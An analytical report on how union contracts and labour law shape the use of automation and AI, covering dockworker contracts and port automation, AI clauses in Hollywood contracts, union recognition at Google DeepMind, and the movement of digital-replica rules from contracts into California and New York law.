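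The industry study has two other weaknesses, which bias its result in opposite directions. It treats 2015 as the last year before automation, but UCLA dates TraPac's first automated equipment to 2014. If construction and testing had already reduced hours in 2015, the later growth would look larger than it was. The study also leaves out mechanics, who maintain the new machines and whose work the ILWU secured in its 2008 deal. Including them would probably make the result more favorable to automation.

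Worker counts are limited evidence of how automation affects jobs. S&P Global, citing employers, reported that the number of longshore workers paid for at least one hour in the local union covering the two ports grew from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Someone who worked one shift counts the same as someone who worked all year. Trade was also booming, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that growth or decline in trade when automation arrives may outweigh automation's effect on jobs. Losses were clearer at the Patrick terminal in Sydney, where the workforce fell from 436 to 213 within two years after automated straddle carriers were introduced in 2014.

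A simulation by Los Angeles County's economic development corporation projected between 3,480 and 6,450 fewer jobs after ten years, even though it assumed that automation would raise productivity by 10%. It modelled a much larger change, in which operators automate between half and nine-tenths of the jobs at risk.

### Who bears the loss

Automation still reduced the work on each container under the West Coast contract, but the contract affected who lost out. According to Michigan Public's *Before the holiday season, workers at America's busiest ports are fighting* (2022), the terminals laid off no union dockworkers in 2020 or 2021. Registered members had the pay guarantee, and cargo was plentiful.

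The loss falls first on casual workers, who take the shifts that members leave. More than 10,000 people are in the casual pool at the two ports. They have no union vote or medical benefits, and they need to accumulate hours to become members, so less work means a longer wait. The 1960 agreement also limited its guarantee to men who were already fully registered, so both contracts protected existing members better than people hoping to join.

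The jobs that remain have changed too. Rebecca Schlarb, a former clerk at Long Beach Container Terminal, told Michigan Public that she now tracks driverless vehicles and cranes on six monitors and deals with breakdowns two or three times a shift. She likes the work, but many of her colleagues have refused jobs at automated terminals. The 2022 West Coast contract created the formal position of "automation clerk" for people who monitor the machines and deal with containers the machines can't handle.

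### Whether the contracts slow automation

The widest comparison is in *Port Technology*, a March 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ports as of June 2023, counting a port as using a technology if at least one of its terminals did.

| Technology | US ports (of 10) | Foreign ports (of 10) |
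|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | 10 | 10 |
| AI or machine-learning systems | 5 | 10 |
| Automated yard cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Driverless guided vehicles | 1 | 7 |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | 0 | 6 |

US ports clearly lag in heavy equipment. Union contracts are part of the reason, according to GAO's interviews. Most of the 18 US port authorities and terminal operators it interviewed said labour issues had affected decisions on automation. A few had decided against automated equipment because they expected union resistance or were concerned for their workforce, and a few said minimum staffing rules reduced the savings from automation.

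Comparing the two coasts suggests that contracts explain only part of the gap. West Coast employers have had an explicit right to automate since 2008, while the East Coast contract bans full automation. Yet each coast has two of the four US ports with automated yard cranes. Neither coast had remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, although only the East Coast contract forbids them.

Cost seems to matter at least as much. One person told GAO that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEUs a year to justify the investment, more than most US ports handle. Others estimated that recovering the cost takes 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the machines may be worn out. Foreign ports also move more containers directly from one ship to another, which is simpler to automate than loading trucks and trains.

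The coasts differ most clearly in the kind of automation they use. Driverless vehicles operate in Los Angeles and Long Beach but not on the East Coast, as one would expect if the ILA's ban has an effect. California's emissions rules are another possible explanation, because a few operators told GAO they had bought electric driverless vehicles to replace diesel trucks.

GAO also described two unnamed operators with different results. The first built an automated terminal on empty land beside its existing one. The new equipment needed fewer workers, but the extra cargo created hundreds of jobs. The second spent ten years rebuilding existing terminals. It doubled its capacity and created more skilled positions, but employed fewer longshoremen and had more frequent equipment breakdowns. Both accounts came from the companies, and much of GAO's other evidence is also opinion from people with a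 stake in the answer. Still, the contrast helps explain why general claims about automation and port jobs so often conflict.

### Case studies of AI agreements

The evidence on AI is mostly about how unions gain influence. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the International Labour Organization, draws on interviews, archives, earlier research and news reports from five regions. Its main cases include SAG-AFTRA's campaign for AI rules, agreements at Deutsche Telekom and IBM in Germany, the Culinary Union in Las Vegas, a dispute over facial recognition at the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai, and a union of content moderators in Kenya.

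They conclude that bargaining over AI works better under three conditions. The agreement must be hard for employers to escape, for example by outsourcing the work. Workers need institutions that give them a collective voice. And unions need to include people in less secure jobs, such as contractors, rather than protect only existing members. The docks meet the first condition unusually well, since a shipping line that wants to reach New York has to use its harbour. The position of casual workers in California shows how a strong union can fall short on the third.

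The paper draws on a theory of "productive constraints", in which rules that block the cheapest ways of cutting costs push employers to invest in skills and better work. The 1960 agreement fits this theory poorly, because productivity rose when employers escaped the union's rules. But whether a constraint is productive depends on what it makes the employer do. The union's rules had mostly required extra labour, whereas a rule that a journalist must edit AI summaries affects the quality of the product.

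Case studies like these can show how a union won a rule and why management accepted it, but not how many jobs the rule saved or whether it slowed the technology. The researchers looked for places where worker representatives had engaged with AI, so there is no matching group of workplaces without bargaining for comparison.

### Film and television jobs since 2023

Film and television jobs in the United States declined after 2023, when the first AI clauses took effect, but the decline is not evidence for or against the clauses.

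Any effect of the AI rules is hard to separate from other changes at the time. The 2023 strikes stopped most production, the rules came with large pay rises, and studios were already ordering fewer series.

The clauses also cover all the major studios at once, so there is no comparable group of studios without them. Productions outside the contracts differ in budget, location and type, so a simple comparison would measure those differences too.

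The clauses are also unlikely to have caused a large fall, because a studio that makes a series without AI owes almost nothing extra under them and so has little reason to cancel it. They couldn't have prevented the fall either. The writers' article protects pay and credit when a studio hires someone to work on a script, but no clause obliges the studio to order the script. Any jobs the rules have saved were probably on projects that went ahead, such as writing a first draft that a studio might otherwise have had a chatbot write.

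Better evidence could come from rules that start on a fixed date, such as the actors' right to refuse AI dubbing from July 2027. Researchers could compare how studios dub films that started shooting shortly before and shortly after that date, and what they pay actors for it. They would have to check whether producers started filming early to avoid the rule. Researchers could also compare commercials with films, because advertisers have had to pay a fixed fee for some synthetics under the commercials contract since 2025 and film studios have not.

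Better data on dock work may be available by the next negotiation. The current East Coast contract required every port to supply payroll, hours and staffing records to a central system by October 2025. With these records, the ILA and USMX could track working hours before and after a terminal installs new cranes, which would help settle disagreements like the one between the two California studies. But a joint committee of the union and employers controls access to the records, so outside researchers may never see them.

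## Whose use of AI can a collective agreement not reach?

Most US employers can adopt AI without restrictions from a union contract, because their workers don't have one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) put union membership in 2025 at 10.0% of wage and salary workers, half the 1983 rate. The rate was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. Union contracts also covered 1.8 million workers who had not joined a union.

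Union membership is especially low in some industries made up largely of desk work, including finance (0.8%), insurance (1.2%) and professional and technical services (1.3%). Education is the big exception, with 32.5% of teachers, trainers and librarians in unions. But most of them work for governments, which the National Labor Relations Act does not cover, so whether they can bargain, and over what, depends on state law.

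The figures leave out self-employed people altogether. The Act also excludes independent contractors, supervisors and farm workers.

### Countries where agreements cover whole sectors

Coverage is low partly because, under US law, a union usually has to win each workplace separately and no authority can impose a private-sector agreement on the rest of an industry. Figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the late 2010s show how much coverage varies between countries. The US figure is for 2025.

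| Country | Workers covered (approx.) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| France | 98% | The government extends sector agreements to all employers |
| Austria | 98% | Most firms must belong to the chamber that bargains for employers |
| Sweden | 88% | Most employers choose to join an association that bargains |
| Germany | 54% | Sector agreements mostly bind only association members |
| United Kingdom | 27% | Most private-sector bargaining is with single employers |
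| United States | 11% | Most bargaining is with single employers |

In France, extension starts with an ordinary sector agreement between employers' associations and unions. The unions that sign must have at least 30% of the vote in workplace elections across the sector, counting only votes for unions large enough to bargain there, and unions with a majority can block the agreement. One of the organisations asks the labour minister to extend the agreement, or the minister starts the process. The ministry publishes a notice inviting comments, and a national commission of unions and employers gives its opinion. The minister can leave out unlawful clauses or refuse the extension, for example because it would harm competition too much. Once the minister signs the order, the agreement binds every employer in the sector, including those that never joined an association.

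An order extending an agreement lapses when the agreement stops having effect, so an extended AI rule can still have an end date. Since 2017, company agreements have also overridden sector agreements on most subjects, with exceptions such as minimum pay. A publisher could therefore probably avoid a sector-wide limit on chatbots by reaching a different agreement with its own unions.

Extension also applies only within the sector. An extended film agreement would bind every film producer in France but not the company that supplies their AI model.

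### What an employer must bargain over

A union can force an employer to bargain only about mandatory subjects, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether adopting labour-saving technology is one. *Fibreboard* and *First National Maintenance* support different answers because their facts differ.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), the contracting-out case, the Court stressed that the company had invested no capital and had not changed its basic operation. The company wanted cheaper labour, and the union could have offered savings. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee. The union had no control over the fee, so bargaining was unlikely to save the jobs. The Court said that employers must bargain over such decisions only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a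 footnote, it declined to say how this test applied to automation.

Under this reasoning, a union can more easily demand bargaining over a chatbot that takes a reporter's tasks than over an automated crane. Software that monitors workers is probably a mandatory subject of bargaining too. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the NLRB held that employers must bargain over hidden cameras at work, and software that records keystrokes or ranks crane operators by speed looks similar.

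The choice of products and customers is much harder for a union to reach. *First National Maintenance* put product design among the decisions too remote from employment to require bargaining, so a union could hardly make a US laboratory bargain over whether to sell a model to an army.

The duty to bargain over effects applies more widely, but the employer can still install the software, and the penalty for not bargaining is often small. When an employer closes a workplace without bargaining over the effects, the NLRB usually orders limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks' wages.

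Employers and unions may also bargain over other lawful subjects if both are willing, but under *Borg-Warner* (1958) neither may refuse to sign a contract unless the other gives way on one of them. The East Coast ban on fully automated terminals shows how much a union can win when employers agree to discuss a subject that the law might not require them to bargain over.

### Binding companies that never signed

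Since 1959, section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act has banned most agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with another company. Congress wanted to keep neutral firms out of other people's labour disputes. A writers' contract therefore could not require studios to boycott an AI company for employing non-union staff.

Read literally, the ban would also outlaw many clauses that protect workers' existing jobs. In *National Woodwork* (1967), Philadelphia carpenters refused to hang doors that a factory had already cut and fitted, as their contract allowed. The Supreme Court upheld the clause because it protected work that carpenters had traditionally done on site. This and later cases established the work preservation test, under which a clause must aim to keep work that the union's members have traditionally done, and the employer that signs it must have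 the power to assign that work.

The dockworkers tested how this applies when technology changes the work itself. Before containers, longshoremen loaded cargo piece by piece at the pier. Containers let other companies pack it in warehouses inland. The ILA and employers agreed to the Rules on Containers, which reserved for longshoremen the packing and unpacking of many containers that outside firms would otherwise have handled within 50 miles of the port. Shipping lines paid $1,000 for each violation.

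The NLRB found the rules unlawful because it regarded the packing done in warehouses as other people's work. In 1980 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the NLRB should have asked what work longshoremen did before containers and whether the rules were an attempt to preserve it. On reconsideration, the NLRB accepted most of the rules but objected to their use against some truckers and warehouses. It believed that containers had eliminated the corresponding work on the pier, so the longshoremen were trying to acquire new work. In 1985 the Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. A union may bargain to keep work that an invention has made unnecessary, and harm to outsiders does not make the agreement unlawful if its aim is to preserve work.

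The longshoremen still lost the main rules, under a different law. In 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, found that the rules discriminated against some cargo owners and businesses, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision the next year. The USMX contract still keeps the Rules on Containers in force for its term, but the printed text skips from the definitions to Rule 3, on moving containers by truck in batches, presumably because the parties removed the rules that the Commission had struck down.

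The 1985 ruling would help writers defend a clause that stopped studios from buying chatbot scripts from an outside supplier, because writing first drafts is traditionally writers' work and studios decide who does it. Harm to the supplier would not by itself count against the clause. The ruling would help writers much less to control how an AI company trains its models, because training was never their work and the studios don't control it.

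### Clauses that follow the equipment

A union can reach some outsiders indirectly by requiring a signatory to put a condition in its own contracts. The dock contract does this for chassis, the wheeled frames on which trucks carry containers. Shipping lines once owned most chassis, but many sold their fleets to leasing companies that had no contract with the ILA.

Under Article X, a shipping line that sells or transfers chassis to such a company must include a term in the sale contract requiring the buyer to keep using the ILA mechanics the seller used until 30 September 2030. The buyer must also agree to impose the same requirement on anyone to whom it resells the chassis by that date, and accept that a court may order it to comply. The seller must send the ILA evidence that the contract includes these terms.

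The buyer is therefore bound by its purchase without signing a union contract. The clause stays close to the work preservation test, since it covers only mechanics who already did the work, and the article disclaims any expansion of the union's jurisdiction. Its weakness is that it does not apply when a leasing company buys new chassis from a manufacturer, because no signatory has sold them.

Under the actors' rule on digital replicas, by contrast, the studio stays liable unless the union approves a buyer that has accepted the contract's rules. This gives the studio a reason to choose its buyer carefully, but a buyer that hasn't accepted the rules has no obligation to the actor under the contract. The writers have neither kind of rule for scripts licensed as training data. They could ask for one like the chassis clause that would let studios license scripts only to AI companies that accept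 certain limits on their use.

Other parts of the dock contract guard against moving the work. If technology allows a signatory to do covered work somewhere else, Article VII requires the new site to be in the port area and use ILA labour, so an operator could not move its remote crane desks to a cheaper city. Signatories' containers also stay under ILA jurisdiction when they travel on another company's ship.

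### People with no seat at the table

Drafting of this kind works when a signatory sells something or controls where the work happens. It does little about a studio that never signs. A small producer can make an AI-generated series without the guilds as long as it doesn't need their members, and cheaper AI production will make that easier. Such producers usually feel pressure to sign because they want professional actors and writers, but AI may let them do without both.

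Freelancers also face a legal obstacle. Most film actors and screenwriters are employees for the length of a job, so they can bargain together. The law usually treats book illustrators and novelists as independent businesses, which can face antitrust claims if they agree on prices or terms. In 2022 the European Commission adopted guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively without that risk. The United States has no general equivalent.

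Audiences and readers benefit from some clauses but have no right to enforce them. Politico's readers were better off when its AI summaries disappeared, but only the union could bring the case, and it could instead have traded the rule away for higher pay. A union owes a legal duty of fair representation to the workers in its bargaining unit, but not to viewers who want to know whether a face on screen is real or to people who want cheaper films.

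### Costs for everyone else

Employers and economists sceptical of unions argue that contracts like these protect existing workers at other people's expense. On the docks, shipping lines pass costs on to the companies whose goods they carry, and those companies have no vote on the contract. The strongest evidence that rules can also push work away is in the dock contract, where the parties describe packing and unpacking containers as work the union has to try to reacquire. They accept that it has a chance only with workers on locally competitive pay "without any restrictive rules".

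Large employers may also use a union to burden smaller rivals. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company alleged that the union had agreed with large mines to help them mechanise and to impose the same high wages on small mines that could not afford them. The Supreme Court held that unions' usual protection from antitrust law would not cover such a deal. A union may seek the same terms from every employer, but it can't promise one group of employers to impose them on the others. If the major studios and the guilds agreed to force costly AI rules on small producers, the producers could cite this case.

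The cost to consumers is easy to exaggerate, however. At $5.10 a ton, the dock contract's container royalties add about $77 to the cost of moving a container that holds 15 tons, while moving one from Asia usually costs thousands of dollars. The cost of limiting automation is less clear, because many US ports may be too small to justify investing in it anyway.

Cheap automation also harms the workers it displaces, who didn't agree to it, so the lack of a vote for outsiders counts against both outcomes. Group bargaining keeps the major studios from undercutting one another, but that helps less as non-signatories get better at competing. A rule against synthetic performers costs a studio little while audiences want human stars, but it could put union members out of work if viewers came to accept synthetic performers made elsewhere.

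### Bargaining at AI laboratories

The most important companies that agreements with studios and ports do not cover are those that build the models. A union of their own staff could in principle bargain over decisions that no studio or port controls, but none appears to have won bargaining rights over how a leading laboratory's models are used. The most advanced attempt is at Google DeepMind in London.

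The campaign for union recognition at Google DeepMind grew after Google dropped its commitments in 2025 not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Staff wanted an independent ethics body and a right to refuse certain projects on moral grounds. In May 2026, DeepMind staff voted by 98% to seek recognition, but only union members took part in the vote. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize".

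Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. This opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union. By December a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was approaching, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), published in a newsletter sympathetic to the organisers. To win, the union needs more votes for than against.

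Winning the ballot would not give staff a right to bargain over military contracts. Under the UK's statutory procedure, a union can compel an employer to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays, unless the employer agrees to more. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that DeepMind described the request it had declined in those terms. Employees told Steinhorn that management now argues that bargaining can't cover which projects they work on. Management seems to be right about what the law compels.

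Staff would have to win the rest through pressure, and they have some leverage. Researchers of this kind are scarce, and Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind worries about losing them. But a strike would slow new research much sooner than it would stop customers from using models they already had. Google has meanwhile made a smaller concession to another union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company will let Prospect recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of access. Access lets a union look for members but gives it no right to negotiate.

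If Google agreed to a right of refusal, whether workers could enforce it would depend on the form of the agreement. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not a legally enforceable contract unless it is in writing and says otherwise. The usual solution is to make its terms part of each worker's employment contract. A right to refuse a project would fit well there because one person can exercise it, but an ethics body with power over the company's contracts would not. Even a firm right of refusal would only let a London researcher act on their conscience. It would not stop the project, because Google could assign the work to staff in another country.

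## How do contract rules on AI become law?

Spillover happens when a contract rule moves into law or into workplaces the contract does not cover. A statute can bind studios, advertisers and publishers that never signed a union contract. Unions often say their contracts have led to such laws, and the timing seems to support them. Hollywood actors won consent rules for digital replicas in November 2023, and California and New York passed replica laws within about a year.

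A law's passage after a contract is weak evidence that the contract influenced it, because a strike that wins a clause also puts the subject in the news, and legislators can respond to the news without reading the clause. A union that sponsored the bill clearly wanted the law, but it might have wanted the same law without a contract. The best evidence is distinctive wording that appears in the contract and in later drafts of the bill but not in early ones, especially if the legislative record shows who asked for it. California's law on replica contracts has such a record.

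### The studios ask for the contract's wording

California Assembly member Ash Kalra put forward his first bill on digital replicas, AB 459, during the actors' strike. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that it appeared a day before the legislature finished for the year, so lawmakers could not consider it until 2024. The actors settled two months after the bill appeared, so the idea of a law cannot have come from their contract. Kalra's 2024 bill, AB 2602, had much the same content. Its sponsors, which in California are the organisations that propose a bill and campaign for it, were SAG-AFTRA and the California Labor Federation.

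The actors' contract shaped the bill's wording. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, objected that AB 2602 was "an effort to legislate a subject of collective bargaining" and would override the new agreement, but it also asked for changes. According to an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024), the proposed amendments met most of these requests, and some of them reflected the contract. The version of 25 April 2024, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB2602* (2024), contains the new wording.

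| | Actors' contract, 2023 | AB 2602 before the studios' requests | AB 2602 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the use | "reasonably specific description of the intended use" | Must "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses" | "reasonably specific description of the intended uses" |
| Form of consent | "clear and conspicuous", and signed or initialled separately | If a lawyer negotiates, a "standalone written agreement" | If a lawyer negotiates, terms stated "clearly and conspicuously" in a signed or initialled writing |
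| Result if the description is missing | The producer has broken the contract | The clause is unenforceable if the performer also had no lawyer or union | The same |

The bill copied the contract's wording at the studios' request. The union's original version was stricter because it required contracts to detail every proposed use, not just describe the use reasonably well. According to a summary from the advertisers' Joint Policy Committee (2024), the law mirrors the contract, and the MPA moved from opposition to neutrality after the amendments. The Assembly passed the bill by 62 votes to none. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) listed no opponents and described the bill as "building off the negotiated settlement".

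The studios had little reason to keep fighting the law, because their contract already held them to a similar rule and the law would also cover their non-union competitors. *Pennington*, the 1965 coal case, also protects joint efforts to persuade the government, so a union and its employers may campaign together for a law that binds everyone.

### A weaker rule for people without a union

As enacted, the California Legislature's *AB-2602 Contracts against public policy* (2024) protects performers less than the contract does. It makes a replica clause unenforceable only if all three conditions are met: the clause lets the replica replace work the person would have done, it lacks a reasonably specific description, and the person signed it without suitable representation.

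Suppose a voice actor with no union signs away rights to future uses of her voice. The clause is enforceable if a lawyer negotiated those rights for her and the terms are clear, even if it describes the uses vaguely. It is also enforceable if she had no lawyer but the contract lists specific uses, such as one audiobook and one video game. Under the actors' union contract, a producer generally needs a specific description every time. One passage of the Assembly committee's analysis suggests that even a specific clause would be unenforceable if the performer had no representation, but the law's text doesn't support that reading.

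The drafters also loosened a safeguard. The April version required terms negotiated by a lawyer to be in a separate document or in an employment contract that the performer had separately signed or initialled. The enacted law accepts any "contract or other writing" that the performer has signed or initialled, so the replica terms can again appear among many others.

The law protects people with old agreements more than the contract does. It covers new replica performances from 1 January 2025, even if the person signed years earlier. The Assembly analysis quoted a clause granting rights in a performer's "actual or simulated" voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity". A new union contract would not help a non-union performer who had signed that clause.

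The law doesn't protect performers whose union contract "expressly addresses" replicas. This exemption answers the studios' complaint that the law would override the agreement, but it doesn't require the contract to protect performers well. A union that agreed to a weak replica clause could leave its members with less protection than performers without a union.

### Replicas of the dead

California's governor signed AB 1836, which covers performers who have died, on the same day as AB 2602, 17 September 2024. Its link to the contract is weaker than AB 2602's. SAG-AFTRA also sponsored this bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024), but it amends a 1984 statute that lets heirs control commercial use of a dead celebrity's likeness. That statute exempted films and other expressive works. Anyone who now puts a replica of a dead performer in a film without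 the rights holder's consent owes at least $10,000.

The MPA opposed this bill more strongly. It accepted the exemptions for news, satire and similar uses but objected that the draft applied them only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech. The MPA argued that filmmakers would have to win a constitutional argument before they could rely on an exemption. The bill's author agreed to delete the phrase and widen an exemption for historical and biographical works. Both California laws took effect in January 2025 and remain in force.

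### New York's three laws

New York's replica bill also predates the actors' settlement. It was introduced on 13 October 2023, less than four weeks before the strike ended, according to LegiScan's *NY A08138*. The first version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general obligations law*, would have voided an offending clause entirely. The enacted version, the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas*, voids the clause only for new performances by a replica. Like the contract, it also requires "a reasonably specific description of the intended use". The shared phrase suggests that the wording came from the contract or the union's drafts, but no record like California's shows who added it. The law has been in force since January 2025.

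In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed two more bills that SAG-AFTRA had championed, according to NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*. One requires consent to use a dead performer's replica in films and similar works, much like AB 1836. The other requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) lists penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The disclosure rule took effect on 9 June 2026.

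The law firm Loeb & Loeb notes that the disclosure law's definition closely follows SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract. The bill may not have come from the contract, because legislators introduced an earlier version in the 2023–24 session (the New York State Senate's *S8420A* (2025)) and the contract with the synthetic fee dates from 2025.

Only the definition seems to have moved from contract to law, since the duties are different. The contract makes some advertisers pay for using a synthetic, and the money goes to the union's members and benefit funds. The law instead requires advertisers to tell viewers when they use one. An advertiser outside the contract can therefore use a synthetic without paying anyone, as long as it discloses this. But viewers now have a protection that the union can't trade away for higher pay.

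Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty to disclose depends on whether a synthetic performer, as the law defines it, appears in the advertisement, regardless of whether the advertisement misleads anyone. This makes the law easier to apply than an ordinary rule against deceptive advertising, but it also makes the definition more important.

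### The NO FAKES Act

The federal NO FAKES Act would give individuals an intellectual property right in their voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Online platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). An open letter from SAG-AFTRA members supporting the bill drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). In July the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

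Senators published the first draft in October 2023, again during the strike. The version introduced in 2025 required a replica licence to contain a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and limited a living person's licence to ten years. It exempted licences governed by a collective agreement that addresses replicas. Its wording and its deference to union contracts look similar to those of the state laws.

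All three replica proposals, in California, New York and Congress, appeared within about five weeks in the autumn of 2023, before any studio had signed the clause. The strike probably did more than the contract to prompt them. The contract added wording that the studios had already accepted, which led an opponent of the California proposal to become neutral.

### Port money with conditions

Federal port funding shows a looser connection between contract rules and law. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $3 billion to cut pollution at ports. It defined eligible equipment and technology as zero-emission, and as "human-operated" or "human-maintained". The EPA read this strictly and required equipment to be both human-operated and human-maintained. In July 2024 it deleted the word "automatic" from a list of equipment covered by a related waiver.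 *Technical Amendment to May 15, 2024, General Applicability Public Interest Waiver* (Goffman, 2024) explains that the word might mislead ports into thinking they could get money for equipment without a human operator.

Ports may not spend grants from the federal Maritime Administration's Port Infrastructure Development Program on fully automated cargo equipment if the Transportation Secretary determines that it would cause a net loss of jobs. "Fully automated" can include equipment that a person operates remotely. This definition is broader than the East Coast dock contract's "devoid of human interaction", but the condition applies only where jobs would be lost.

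Dockworkers' unions have long lobbied against public money for automation, and East Coast contracts restricted automation before 2022. But neither condition uses the contract's definition, so the only evidence that the contract rules spread into law is that the unions wanted such conditions and the contract restrictions came first.

The EPA's condition mostly reinforced what East Coast employers had already promised, but it stopped West Coast employers from using this money to exercise their contractual right to automate. The West Coast union thus recovered, through Congress, a little of what it had given up in bargaining, although employers can still buy driverless vehicles with their own money. The gain was temporary, because Congress cancelled the uncommitted part of the fund in 2025.

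### Laws that decide what unions may bargain over

Existing law sometimes limits what a contract can say about AI. In Washington State, a 2002 statute prohibits many employees of state agencies and public colleges from bargaining over technology, KUOW reported. Their unions therefore can't win a clause on the choice of an AI tool.

The Washington State Legislature's *HB 1622* would have required public employers to bargain over the decision to adopt or modify AI if it affected wages, hours or other working conditions. The bill defined AI as machine learning and related technology, so it might not have covered a scheduling program built from fixed rules.

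April Sims, president of the state's labour council, argued that agencies already have to bargain over changes to working conditions, but that without the bill they do so after installing the system. The Association of Washington Cities (AWC, 2025) replied that the bill would take a decision away from management, make negotiations more expensive and possibly keep cities from using the best tools. Bargaining after installation usually comes too late to change the choice of system, but under the bill a city that buys dozens of programs with AI features could face a negotiation over each.

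According to GeekWire, the House passed the bill in 2025, mostly along party lines, but it stalled in the Senate. In 2026 it didn't get a House floor vote. AWC's *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (2026) reported that technology companies had joined public employers in opposing it.

New York's LOADinG Act of 2024, which regulates state agencies' use of automated decision systems, bars these systems from displacing employees or impairing rights under existing collective agreements. It protects clauses that unions have already won but does not require agencies to negotiate new ones.

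Contracts can also leave a question to courts and legislatures. The writers' contract reserves the guild's claims over AI training, so judges and legislators have much of the power to decide what the writers can ask for in 2030.

### Why states can't simply copy a contract

Washington's bill covered only public employers because the Supreme Court has held that the National Labor Relations Act displaces many state laws on private-sector bargaining, even where the Act doesn't mention them.

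Under the 1959 *Garmon* doctrine, states may not regulate conduct that the Act arguably protects or prohibits. The Act prohibits employers from refusing to bargain, so a state law forcing a private publisher to negotiate over chatbots would almost certainly fail. A 2025 New York law would have let the state's labour board handle private-sector cases, but a federal judge blocked it that November in a suit brought by Amazon. States have more freedom with workers the Act leaves out. The Stand, a labour news site in Washington state, reported in 2026 that the legislature there had passed a bill on collective bargaining for such workers.

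The *Machinists* doctrine bars states from regulating conduct that the National Labor Relations Act neither protects nor prohibits because Congress meant to leave it to economic pressure. In the 1976 case, union members refused to work overtime during a contract dispute, and Wisconsin ordered them to end the refusal. The Supreme Court held that the state could not take away this form of pressure. The doctrine also protects employers, and in 1994 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against permanently replacing strikers.

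Under these doctrines, states can copy only some parts of the actors' contract. A rule that a producer needs consent for a replica looks like a minimum employment standard, and in *Metropolitan Life* (1985) the Court let states set such standards even though they affect what unions bargain for. The 2026 contract bans using replicas of striking actors, but a state law doing the same would probably fail under *Machinists* because it would deprive studios of a way to withstand a strike. A state law requiring producers to notify the union and bargain over synthetics would conflict with *Garmon*.

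Federal labor law probably does not preempt the exemption for union contracts in AB 2602. In *Fort Halifax* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a Maine law that required severance pay when a plant closed, unless a contract dealt with severance. AB 2602 likewise sets a default and lets a union negotiate different terms.

Congress can override state laws more directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, the day Hochul signed New York's synthetic performer law, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win its cases. The order opposed laws that compel disclosure in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and an advertiser could also try a First Amendment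 argument against New York's law.

The NO FAKES Act would override some state laws. The 2025 version exempted state replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025. Under that wording, California's law on dead performers would remain in force because it took effect a day earlier, but New York's similar law of December 2025 might not.

A governor can also stop a bill that unions support. California's SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems used in decisions such as hiring and discipline, and barred them from relying solely on such a system to fire someone. Notice rules are already common in union contracts, and the bill would have extended them to workers without one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice rules would cover harmless tools as well as risky ones.

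Employers organised against both SB 7 and Washington's HB 1622, and no major group of those employers had already accepted the rule in a contract. AB 2602 met no organised employer resistance, and a major employer group had already accepted its rule in a contract. Three bills are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that a contract helps a law pass mainly by reducing opposition from the employers who signed it.

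### What changes when the rule becomes permanent

California's replica law, AB 2602, has no end date, and its wording already differs from the actors' union contract it copied. It has no equivalent of the union's 2026 limit on scripts written after the shoot. The law still accepts a vague description of a replica's use if that use fits the performer's contract and the "fundamental character" of what was recorded. A producer who writes new lines for a non-union actor's replica during editing can rely on that older, looser test.

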